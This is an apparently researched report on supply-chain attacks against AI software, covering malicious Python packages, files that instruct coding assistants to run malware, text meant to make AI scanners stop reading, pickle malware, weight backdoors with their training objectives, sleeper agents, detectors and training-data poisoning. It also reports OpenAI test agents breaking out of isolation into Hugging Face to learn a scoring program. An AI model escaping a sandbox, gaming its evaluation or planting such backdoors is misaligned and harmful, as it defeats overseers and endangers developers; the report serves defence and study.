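By 2025, monthly downloads of torch and TensorFlow had each grown to well over ten million, according to PyPI's public statistics. LiteLLM, a newer package that connects applications to AI models, had roughly 3.4 million downloads a day when criminals attacked it in March 2026, according to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*. That is about 100 million a month, or 25 times TensorFlow's count in 2021. These figures don't measure the number of users, because automated systems download the same package again each time they build a program.

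### PyTorch and Ultralytics

In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. PyTorch's "nightly" version, which gives developers the latest code before general release, needed a component with the same name. PyTorch kept the real component on its own server, and nobody had registered the name on PyPI before the attacker did. When developers installed the nightly version, the standard Python installer found both packages and took the one from PyPI. This technique, called dependency confusion, works even when the victim types every package name correctly.

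The false package was available from 25 to 30 December and had about 2,300 downloads. It collected details of the user's computer, the keys used to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. The person behind it claimed to be a security researcher, apologised and said they had deleted the data. A researcher could have demonstrated the weakness without copying private keys, but nobody has shown that the person was a spy or a thief. The package did not affect PyTorch's ordinary releases. PyTorch's maintainers renamed the component and registered a harmless placeholder under the new name.

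In December 2024 an attacker compromised a release from Ultralytics, which publishes widely used software for recognising objects in images. GitHub runs automatic jobs for the project whenever an outsider proposes a change. The attacker proposed changes whose names contained commands, and a flaw in the automation caused it to run them. The attacker used the commands to contaminate files that the project later reused when building a release. Ultralytics' own release process then published the contaminated release, although the source code on GitHub was clean.

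The altered versions used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Ultralytics removed them, but within days the attacker published two more using an old access token that the project had not cancelled. The library had been downloaded about 60 million times over its lifetime, but that total is a poor guide to how many people installed the malicious versions. Ultralytics' founder traced the proposed changes to a GitHub user in Hong Kong. That location is weak evidence of who the attacker was and no evidence of a link to the Chinese government, particularly since the malicious code was only used to make money.

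An attacker with the same access could have done far more harm. Machine learning developers often work on computers with expensive chips, private data and unreleased models, all of which would interest a spy. The miner was easy to notice because it kept processors busy, but code that copied a few files might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### TeamPCP's attacks on AI software

TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, spent much of 2026 attacking packages that developers use to build AI applications and other software. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP’s attack spree slows, but threat escalates with ransomware pivot* (2026) reports that the group emerged in 2024, when it broke into badly configured servers to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Some of these servers ran Ray, which spreads machine learning work across many computers. *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation*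 (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Oligo has since linked the group to cryptocurrency mining as early as 2020.

The group reached its best-known AI target through Trivy, a free security tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically on each new version of their code. About three weeks before the main attack, someone exploited a mistake in Trivy's GitHub automation and stole an access token. Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its passwords and tokens, but it did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. In Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua explains that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new ones.

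On 19 March TeamPCP altered 76 of the 77 version labels for the component that runs Trivy on GitHub, according to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise*. Projects that used any of these labels then received malicious code that gave the group access to the passwords and tokens in their build systems.

LiteLLM, one such project, lets companies switch between AI models from different providers, so it often has access to the keys for several AI services. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the Trivy compromise exposed a token, which the attackers used to publish malicious releases of LiteLLM. They uploaded the first at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and another soon afterwards. The malicious code searched for passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. NHS Digital warned that it ran every time the victim started Python, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. Callum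 McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the code disrupted his computer.

Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, puts it at about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital gave a time for PyPI's intervention that implies almost three hours. The shorter figure is more likely, because Daniel Hnyk used PyPI's download data to reach a similar one, 46 minutes. He counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in that time (Willison, 2026, *LiteLLM Hack*). At LiteLLM's usual rate, there would have been about 109,000 downloads of all versions in 46 minutes, so a little under half would have been malicious.

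Many victims got LiteLLM through other packages that depended on it, without choosing it themselves. Hnyk found 2,337 such packages, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

TeamPCP then made money from the stolen secrets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs, and one gang, Vect, announced that it would use TeamPCP's stolen access to attack companies. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) warned that the group's associates would probably keep using stolen credentials long after the original break-ins. Google also said that an intruder with access to a company's AI systems could use them to search for sensitive information, but it did not report that TeamPCP had done so.

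In May the group spread a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which stole developers' publishing credentials and used them to infect more packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that on 11 May researchers found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One was the library that programmers use to send requests to models from Mistral AI, a French company. The altered library put Mistral's customers and their passwords at risk, but it gave the attackers no way to change the models. LiteLLM was not affected this time because it contacted Mistral's service directly instead of through the library.

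Some reports attribute two earlier campaigns to TeamPCP that were probably not its work. In August 2025 attackers compromised nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software, and in September a worm called Shai-Hulud infected more than 180 npm packages. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido, who found no indication that TeamPCP was behind either campaign. TeamPCP later copied the worm, whose original creators remain unknown. The article's own summary nonetheless links the group to the September worm.

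### Coding assistants as a way in

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor have given attackers another route. They use AI models to write software, and they can read a project's files and run commands on the developer's computer. They also automatically load settings from hidden project folders that developers seldom inspect.

TeamPCP's malware, which Google calls Dustmaker, places files in those folders. According to Techzine, the files instruct the assistant to run malicious scripts without the developer noticing. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) explains that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm used a similar method to survive a restart. The worm attached itself to Claude Code and Microsoft's code editor, so the theft began again each time the developer opened either program.

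The group has also tried to reach assistants before a human looks at the code. SiliconANGLE reports that it put malicious code into GitHub repositories that assistants copy, and published altered versions of Model Context Protocol servers, which connect AI models to outside tools and data. To get past AI programs that scan code for malware, it placed text about extreme security breaches at the top of its files, hoping the scanning model would refuse to read further.

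Another attacker had already used AI assistants for part of the theft in the 2025 nx attack. The malware looked for an AI developer tool on the victim's machine and used it to find passwords and other secrets, according to Wiz. Hackers whom Google calls UNC6426 later used a token stolen in that attack to take over a company's cloud systems in about 72 hours.

Attackers can also distribute fake packages as add-ons for AI assistants. In February 2026 researchers found malicious "skills" for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. A skill gives the agent instructions or tools for a task, and some of the malicious ones contained hidden code. OpenClaw's public marketplace now scans every skill before listing it.

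These attacks fit the wider definition of an attack on AI because they exploit the software around a model. They require some knowledge of how assistants behave but hardly any of how models learn. Google's May report similarly finds that attackers in early 2026 had made no breakthrough against frontier models and were targeting the connecting software.

### Who carried out the attacks

The table lists the attacks that affected AI software or, in the case of nx, used an AI tool. No one has publicly attributed any of them to China or Russia.

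| Attack | Way in | Known reach | What the code took | Culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | Same name on PyPI | About 2,300 downloads | Login keys and files | Unidentified; claimed to be a researcher |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Build automation, then an old token | Number of bad installations unknown | Computing power | Unidentified; apparently after money |
| nx, August 2025 | Build automation | Number of bad installations unknown | Passwords and tokens | Unknown |
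| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Token stolen through Trivy | 46,996 downloads | Passwords, tokens and keys | TeamPCP, a criminal group |
| Mistral AI and others, May 2026 | Worm and hijacked build automation | More than 170 packages | Passwords, tokens and keys | TeamPCP, a criminal group |

The case for treating TeamPCP as criminal is strong. The FBI and Google both do so, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the group sells access to AI tools to other criminals. On 26 August 2026 Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, and charged them with offences connected to the group. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police allege both were "principal participants" who received payment in cryptocurrency. Investigators estimate that the campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed over 500,000 credentials.

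Aikido found that TeamPCP had deployed code that erased data on machines in Iran, which might have suggested a political motive. Eriksen considers the group hard to classify, and says it was neither a state actor nor purely ideological. He also thinks it was not especially sophisticated, and that its strength was how quickly it used techniques that others had published. If he is right, a state intelligence service could easily copy its methods.

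At least one state attacks open-source packages. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has blamed a North Korean group for a surge in such attacks. Lohn's forecast is about China and Russia, but North Korea's involvement makes it harder to argue that governments have no use for these attacks.

The public record probably overstates criminals' share of these attacks. TeamPCP stole from everyone at once, and its malicious LiteLLM releases were discovered within hours. A spy who targeted only a few users, as the event-stream attack did, might escape notice for years. The XZ Utils backdoor nearly escaped notice too, and Freund found it largely by luck. Other attacks may remain undiscovered, but that possibility is not evidence that Chinese or Russian hackers have carried them out.

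### What package defences stop

Digital signatures have the same limits in open-source software as in commercial software. They show whether someone swapped or altered a file after it was signed, but they don't help when the publisher is the attacker. Jia Tan's signatures on the backdoored XZ releases were valid.

Trusted publishing protects against stolen passwords and tokens. A registry such as PyPI accepts a release from a project's approved automation, which receives a pass that expires within minutes, so the developers no longer need to store a permanent token that a thief could use months later. Trusted publishing would have blocked the method used against LiteLLM, provided LiteLLM's developers had also cancelled their old tokens. Ultralytics already used trusted publishing but had left an old token active. Telnyx, a communications company whose Python library TeamPCP attacked three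 days after LiteLLM, adopted trusted publishing after the attack.

Attackers can still take control of the automation. In May 2026 TeamPCP hijacked the release process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript tools, and took a temporary credential from the build machine's memory. TanStack said nobody had stolen its npm tokens. The malicious packages carried genuine, accurate certificates of origin, which record where and how a package was built, because TanStack's own system had built the packages. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* reports Google's warning that such packages can pass the automatic trust checks used by AI coding agents.

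A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package inside a program. Lohn recommended extending these inventories to datasets and models. When researchers discover a malicious release, a company with a good inventory can quickly find out whether it has the release and where. An inventory would have particularly helped the many organisations that received LiteLLM through another package. It cannot show that a listed component is malicious, and it may miss a package that a developer installed briefly and then removed. Trivy, the scanner TeamPCP used to reach LiteLLM, is also a popular tool for making these inventories.

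Choosing exact versions of software components, or "pinning" them, would have protected more of LiteLLM's users. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* repeats the company's notice that its official package for Docker, a system for running software in self-contained units, pinned its components and was unaffected. Developers who requested Trivy's component by version number still got malicious code when TeamPCP moved the version labels, so the FBI recommends identifying such components by a fingerprint of their exact contents. The drawback of pinning is that developers who stay on an old version miss fixes for its flaws.

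The FBI also suggests waiting, for example seven days, before installing any new release. A seven-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI withdrew the day they appeared, but not the XZ backdoor, which had been public for about five weeks when Freund noticed the slow logins. Waiting also works only if someone else examines the release in the meantime.

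## Tampering with pretrained models

A developer who checks every package in a project may still download a model from an unknown source. Attackers can put ordinary malware in the model's file that runs when someone opens it, or they can train a backdoor into the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats these as separate problems because they need different defences. Malware in the file attacks the developer's computer, and existing security tools can often find it. A backdoor changes only the model's answers or actions, and a malware scanner will miss it because the weights contain no code.

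### Malicious code in model files

Many model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer that loads the file. In a normal model file, they rebuild the model's weights. An attacker can add a call that connects the computer to the attacker's server, and it runs as soon as the developer loads the model.

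In early 2024, the security firm JFrog found a malicious model on Hugging Face. Loading it gave the attackers full control of the victim's machine, according to Dark Reading's *ML Model Repositories* (2024). The code contacted an address on a South Korean research network, and JFrog thought AI researchers might have made it. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, but in February 2025 another firm, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that the scan had missed because their maker had used an unusual compression format. The files were broken and would not load fully, but the malicious instructions were at the start and ran before the error occurred.

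Safer formats contain no instructions for the loading program to run. Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores the weights as plain numbers, with a short header giving each table's name, size and position, and the program simply copies the numbers into memory. PyTorch still reads pickle files, which do contain instructions, but since January 2025 its loading function has by default accepted only a limited set considered safe.

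These measures don't help a developer who switches off the protection to load an old model, or who runs extra code supplied with a new one. Formats other than pickle are risky too. Adrian Wood, a security engineer at Dropbox, hid code in models made with the Keras library, and Dark Reading reports that the models otherwise worked as intended.

### How an attacker trains a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. An attacker who controls the training can add a second term:

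total loss = loss on clean inputs with correct answers + λ × loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's answers

The number λ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to normal performance. Training a large network can usually make both terms small. A customer who tests the model on ordinary examples measures only the clean term and finds nothing wrong.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network that reads handwritten digits to answer with the next digit up whenever a bright mark appeared in the corner of the image. They did this by adding marked images with false labels to the training set. The network gave the planned wrong answer for more than 99% of marked digits. Its error rate on unmarked digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the marked images.

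A network that classifies American road signs mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on them. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The method also works on language model agents, which use tools on a person's behalf. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers planted backdoors that made such agents send out their users' data. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time in every test. The models lost less than 1% of their score on a standard benchmark, and triggers of two or three words went off by accident in no more than about 0.3% of ordinary queries, so a company running such an agent would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

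### Whether a backdoor survives retraining

A backdoor can survive in a weaker form when a downloaded model is retrained for a new task. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network, trained on American traffic signs, and retrained its last layers on Swedish ones. It then classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor. The trigger still caused extra mistakes but no longer produced a particular answer.

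The researchers strengthened the backdoor before handing the network over by multiplying the weights leading into the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20. After retraining, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below that of a network without the backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful customer might notice.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, found a way to prepare for the victim's retraining. Call the backdoor's loss L_P and the loss on the victim's task L_FT. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and the victim's training takes small steps against ∇L_FT. If the step size is η, each step changes the backdoor's loss by about −η(∇L_P · ∇L_FT). When the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions,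 the product in brackets is negative, so L_P rises and the backdoor fades. The attacker therefore minimises

L_P + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The added term is zero when the victim's training would preserve or strengthen the backdoor, and grows the more the training would weaken it. The attacker can estimate the victim's fine-tuning loss, L_FT, from similar public data without knowing the victim's settings.

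The researchers used the odd letter pairs that Lohn cites as triggers and gave them the internal representation of words that signal approval. Retraining hardly changes their representations because the pairs seldom appear in the victim's data.

In a test on film reviews, the attack made the retrained model classify every triggered negative review as positive. The model's accuracy on clean reviews was 93.1%, against 92.9% for an untouched model. When Kurita and colleagues gave the attacker only reviews from another site, IMDb, the older BadNets method flipped 14.5% of the triggered reviews, while their method flipped 99.8%. But with reviews from Yelp or Amazon, the older method also flipped all of them, so an attacker may not always need the more elaborate one.

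Anthropic later tested whether safety training removes backdoors from language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. The standard safety methods Anthropic tried did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work from the same year in which fine-tuning a model activates its backdoor. A customer who tested such a model on arrival and then fine-tuned it would have tested it before the backdoor was active.

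### Finding a backdoor

In 2021 Lohn could find only one competition for detecting tampered pretrained models, a US programme called TrojAI, and it covered only the simplest image models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the programme, and the standards agency NIST tested each team's detector on models the team had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme had expanded to include language models by its end.

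The most successful approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input that makes the model behave as if someone had planted a backdoor. The table gives its best results in selected rounds, measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Round | Task of the models | Best AUC |
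|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 |
| November 2023 | Examining Android apps | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Examining network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 |

The perfect score on language models is less reassuring because NIST included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers ran four of the detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in a round on question answering the detectors lost little accuracy on weaker backdoors. Still, a weak backdoor could be enough for a spy whose target uses the model thousands of times a day.

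TrojAI did not evaluate models with more than seven billion weights, and frontier models are far larger. Its detectors often needed retuning for each new kind of model. They also raised false alarms, because clean models sometimes learn shortcuts that look like backdoors, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, and Reese and colleagues write that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean. Retraining from scratch may be the only sure remedy, but Musser and colleagues warned in 2023 that it is not always feasible.

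Microsoft released a scanner in February 2026 that looks for backdoors in language models. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner prompts a model with formatting markers to make it repeat fragments of them. It then picks out recurring phrases and tests whether any of them draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt or makes its output unusually predictable. An approximate phrase is often enough, because part of a trigger can usually set off the backdoor.

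Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It was less reliable on backdoors that produce varied output, such as insecure code. A state would probably find these more useful than backdoors that produce a fixed response.

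Its main assumption does not hold for every backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional series, with no fixed wording. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs collected from the model was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

Other methods have similar gaps. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the independent researcher Khilar recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the model. However, Khilar used only two small models, and an attacker who trained a model to defeat the method could push the trigger off the top of the method's list of candidates.

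Backdoors are harder to detect for customers who can't see a model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six models by feeding each one's output back to it as the next input. This method hit the trigger in about 2% of attempts across the six models, and never with Google's Gemma-3.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The method resembles the one used in Juniper's firewalls. The proof doesn't show that anyone can do this to a modern language model.

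Defenders could instead watch for a backdoor being triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites controlled tests in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect when Anthropic's sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with AUC scores above 0.99. An attacker who knew about the classifier might train the model to evade it.

### Model hubs as single points of failure

Developers get many of their models from Hugging Face, so a criminal or spy who could change files there would reach many developers. The simplest way to get that access is to pose as a trusted organization. Dark Reading reports that Wood registered an account that seemed to belong to a well-known brand. The company's own engineers asked, unprompted, to join it so that they could upload their models, which he could then have backdoored.

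In 2024, researchers at Wiz also broke into Hugging Face itself by uploading a malicious pickle model to its service for running models, which they used to get into shared systems. Reese and colleagues write that weak separation between customers let the researchers reach other people's models, including private ones, and that an attacker could have begun modifying them. Wiz reported the flaws instead of exploiting them.

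Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026. Four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

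The break-in shows that outsiders can get into the leading distributor of open models without being state hackers. It is not evidence of Chinese or Russian intentions, because no government ordered it. To poison a model, a saboteur would also have to change the files without their owners noticing, and the changes would have to stay in place long enough for the intended victims to download them.

Having one main hub also helps defenders, because Hugging Face can remove a bad model for everyone at once. It keeps a history of each model's files, so developers can pin a model to a specific version, as they can with software. A fingerprint published on the hub is less useful if an intruder who changes the model can change the fingerprint too. Lohn proposed a separate list of fingerprints for the most critical models and datasets, which would avoid this problem, provided someone had checked the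 original files.

### Models from Chinese companies

Lohn worried that China would build rivals to GitHub and that developers might download tampered resources from them. Since then, Chinese companies have also become major suppliers of open models on Hugging Face. Researchers have tested several of these models for bias and weak security, and DeepSeek's have received the most attention.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published tests of three DeepSeek models. Agents using the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely than agents using American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreak, a technique for bypassing safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated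 four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The centre, which belongs to a government that sees China as its main competitor in AI, compared DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cisco's tests earlier that year included a weaker American model, Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's R1 complied with all 50 harmful requests, and Llama complied with 96% of them. Poor safeguards are therefore not unique to Chinese models, and they are not backdoors, because anyone can exploit them.

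CrowdStrike's findings of November 2025 look more like a backdoor. The company asked R1 to write programs and found serious security flaws in 19% of them. When the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27%. Mentioning other subjects Beijing considers sensitive, including the banned Falun Gong movement and the Uyghurs, could also make the code worse. Anthropic's sleeper agent had likewise written worse code after an apparently irrelevant detail in the prompt, because Anthropic had deliberately trained it to.

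CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had done so. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to avoid certain subjects may come to associate them with bad answers in general. The small effect also fits an accident better. The backdoors in the experiments above mostly worked more than 90% of the time, whereas mentioning Tibet added eight percentage points. That isn't conclusive, because a careful attacker might prefer a weak backdoor that detectors would miss.

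To prove that someone planted a backdoor, investigators would need evidence of intent, such as training records, an insider's testimony or a trigger too arbitrary to have arisen by chance. Biased or insecure output can't prove intent by itself, but it's a good reason not to use a model for sensitive work, whatever the cause.

The original developer's nationality is also a poor guide to whether someone later tampered with a model. The researchers who made agents leak data planted their backdoors in open models from China, France and the United States, and anyone could upload a copy altered this way under a plausible name.

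No government or security firm is known to have publicly attributed a backdoor in a model's weights to China, Russia or any other state. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers had run TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is evidence that crude backdoors are not yet common, but the detectors could easily have missed a weak backdoor or one in a very large model.

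In 2024, Reuters cited a Chinese news report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had sabotaged the training of its models by altering code.

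## Corrupting training data

The ByteDance intern reportedly had access to the company's training code. An outsider can sometimes influence a model without that access, because developers collect much of their training data from people they don't know. Lohn included datasets among the shared resources that governments might corrupt.

### False labels and true ones

The simplest method is to change the labels. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures, and if someone labels enough tanks as lorries, it will start to confuse the two. Random errors do little harm to a large network, but consistent errors can teach it a particular mistake. Gu and colleagues used false labels to make a network misread stop signs that had a sticker on them. The drawbacks for a spy are that the method requires control of the labels and that anyone who looks at a picture can see that its label is wrong.

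Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can do without false labels. The attacker picks a target image t, say a photograph of an aeroplane, and an ordinary image b of something else, say a frog. The attacker then searches for a new image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers with which the network represents an image just before it outputs a label. The first term makes the network's representation of the new image resemble that of the aeroplane, the second keeps the image looking like a frog to a person, and β sets the balance between them. An honest labeller therefore labels it "frog". A network that trains on the image learns to associate that representation with frogs, and so misclassifies the aeroplane as a frog. Its accuracy on other pictures hardly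 changes.

One poisoned image was enough when the victim retrained only the end of an existing network. When the victim retrained the whole network, the internal patterns shifted during training, and the attacker needed about 50 images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in.

These early attacks worked only if the attacker knew the victim's model completely. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) pointed this out and developed a version for unknown models. *MetaPoison* (2020) extended the method to networks that start training from random weights. The attacker still has to choose the target image in advance. The attack might therefore help someone get a known photograph past a filter, but a spy who wants to fool a security camera can't know exactly which frame it will record.

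### Buying into a dataset

An attacker also has to get the poisoned examples into somebody's training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do this.

The first exploits the fact that many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, often from a list that is years old. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put any picture at the listed address.

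The researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets for $60 a year, about 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images, but sent back only an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The new owner of a domain can change a picture but not its caption, so the researchers looked for captions that already suited their purpose. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified their chosen image in 60% of attempts. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image as obscene more than 90% of the time.

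Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already done this. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

The remedy, which Lohn also wanted for software, is to publish a hash of each file and discard any download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now come with hashes. But websites often resize or re-encode their images for innocent reasons, which changes the hash. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million still matched, so a strict check would have discarded more than 60% of the available images. Software libraries don't have this problem, because a published release isn't supposed to change.

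The second way involves Wikipedia, which supplies text for many language models. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on complete copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. A bad edit in one of those copies stays there after a volunteer corrects the live page. Wikipedia copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within half an hour.

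They combined this with records of how quickly volunteers had undone past edits, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and they doubt that anyone could reach such figures in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks offenders. However, an attacker might need to corrupt far fewer articles. Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order, or by holding each copy for a day while volunteers correct it.

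### The 250-document study

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the tokens (words or parts of words) in that text to poison a model, so the largest models, which train on the most text, would be the hardest to poison.

In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random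 tokens.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the poisoned documents being a smaller share of their training data.

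This result alarmed people because an attack that needs a fixed number of documents takes no more work as the training set grows. If the attack instead needed a fixed share p of a training set of T tokens, the attacker would have to supply n = pT/ℓ documents of ℓ tokens each, a number that grows in proportion to T. The poisoned documents in the study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares them with a share of 0.1%, which an earlier experiment had used.

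| Model | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| Hypothetical larger model | 15 trillion | About 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

One person could publish 250 web pages in an afternoon, but publishing 8.9 million would take an organisation. The last row is an extrapolation. Meta reported training its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, but Souly and colleagues tested only up to 260 billion tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at the larger scale.

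In fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues taught Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack required about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones as when there were 1,000. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect.

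### What 250 documents can't yet do

The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. Their other pretraining test made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic said the finding concerned "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A saboteur might use a phrase that makes a chatbot produce gibberish, but a spy would want the chatbot to leak a file or write insecure code, which may take more examples.

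The poison must also survive everything the developer does after pretraining. Souly and colleagues didn't test its survival under realistic conditions, but when they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The backdoors in Anthropic's earlier sleeper agents survived safety training, but researchers had planted them by fine-tuning finished models, which gave them far more control than someone who posts pages on the web.

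*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that earlier studies of poisoned pretraining text, including the 250-document study, looked only at what chatbots write. An attacker who wanted an AI agent to take a harmful action would need the backdoor to survive all of the agent's later training.

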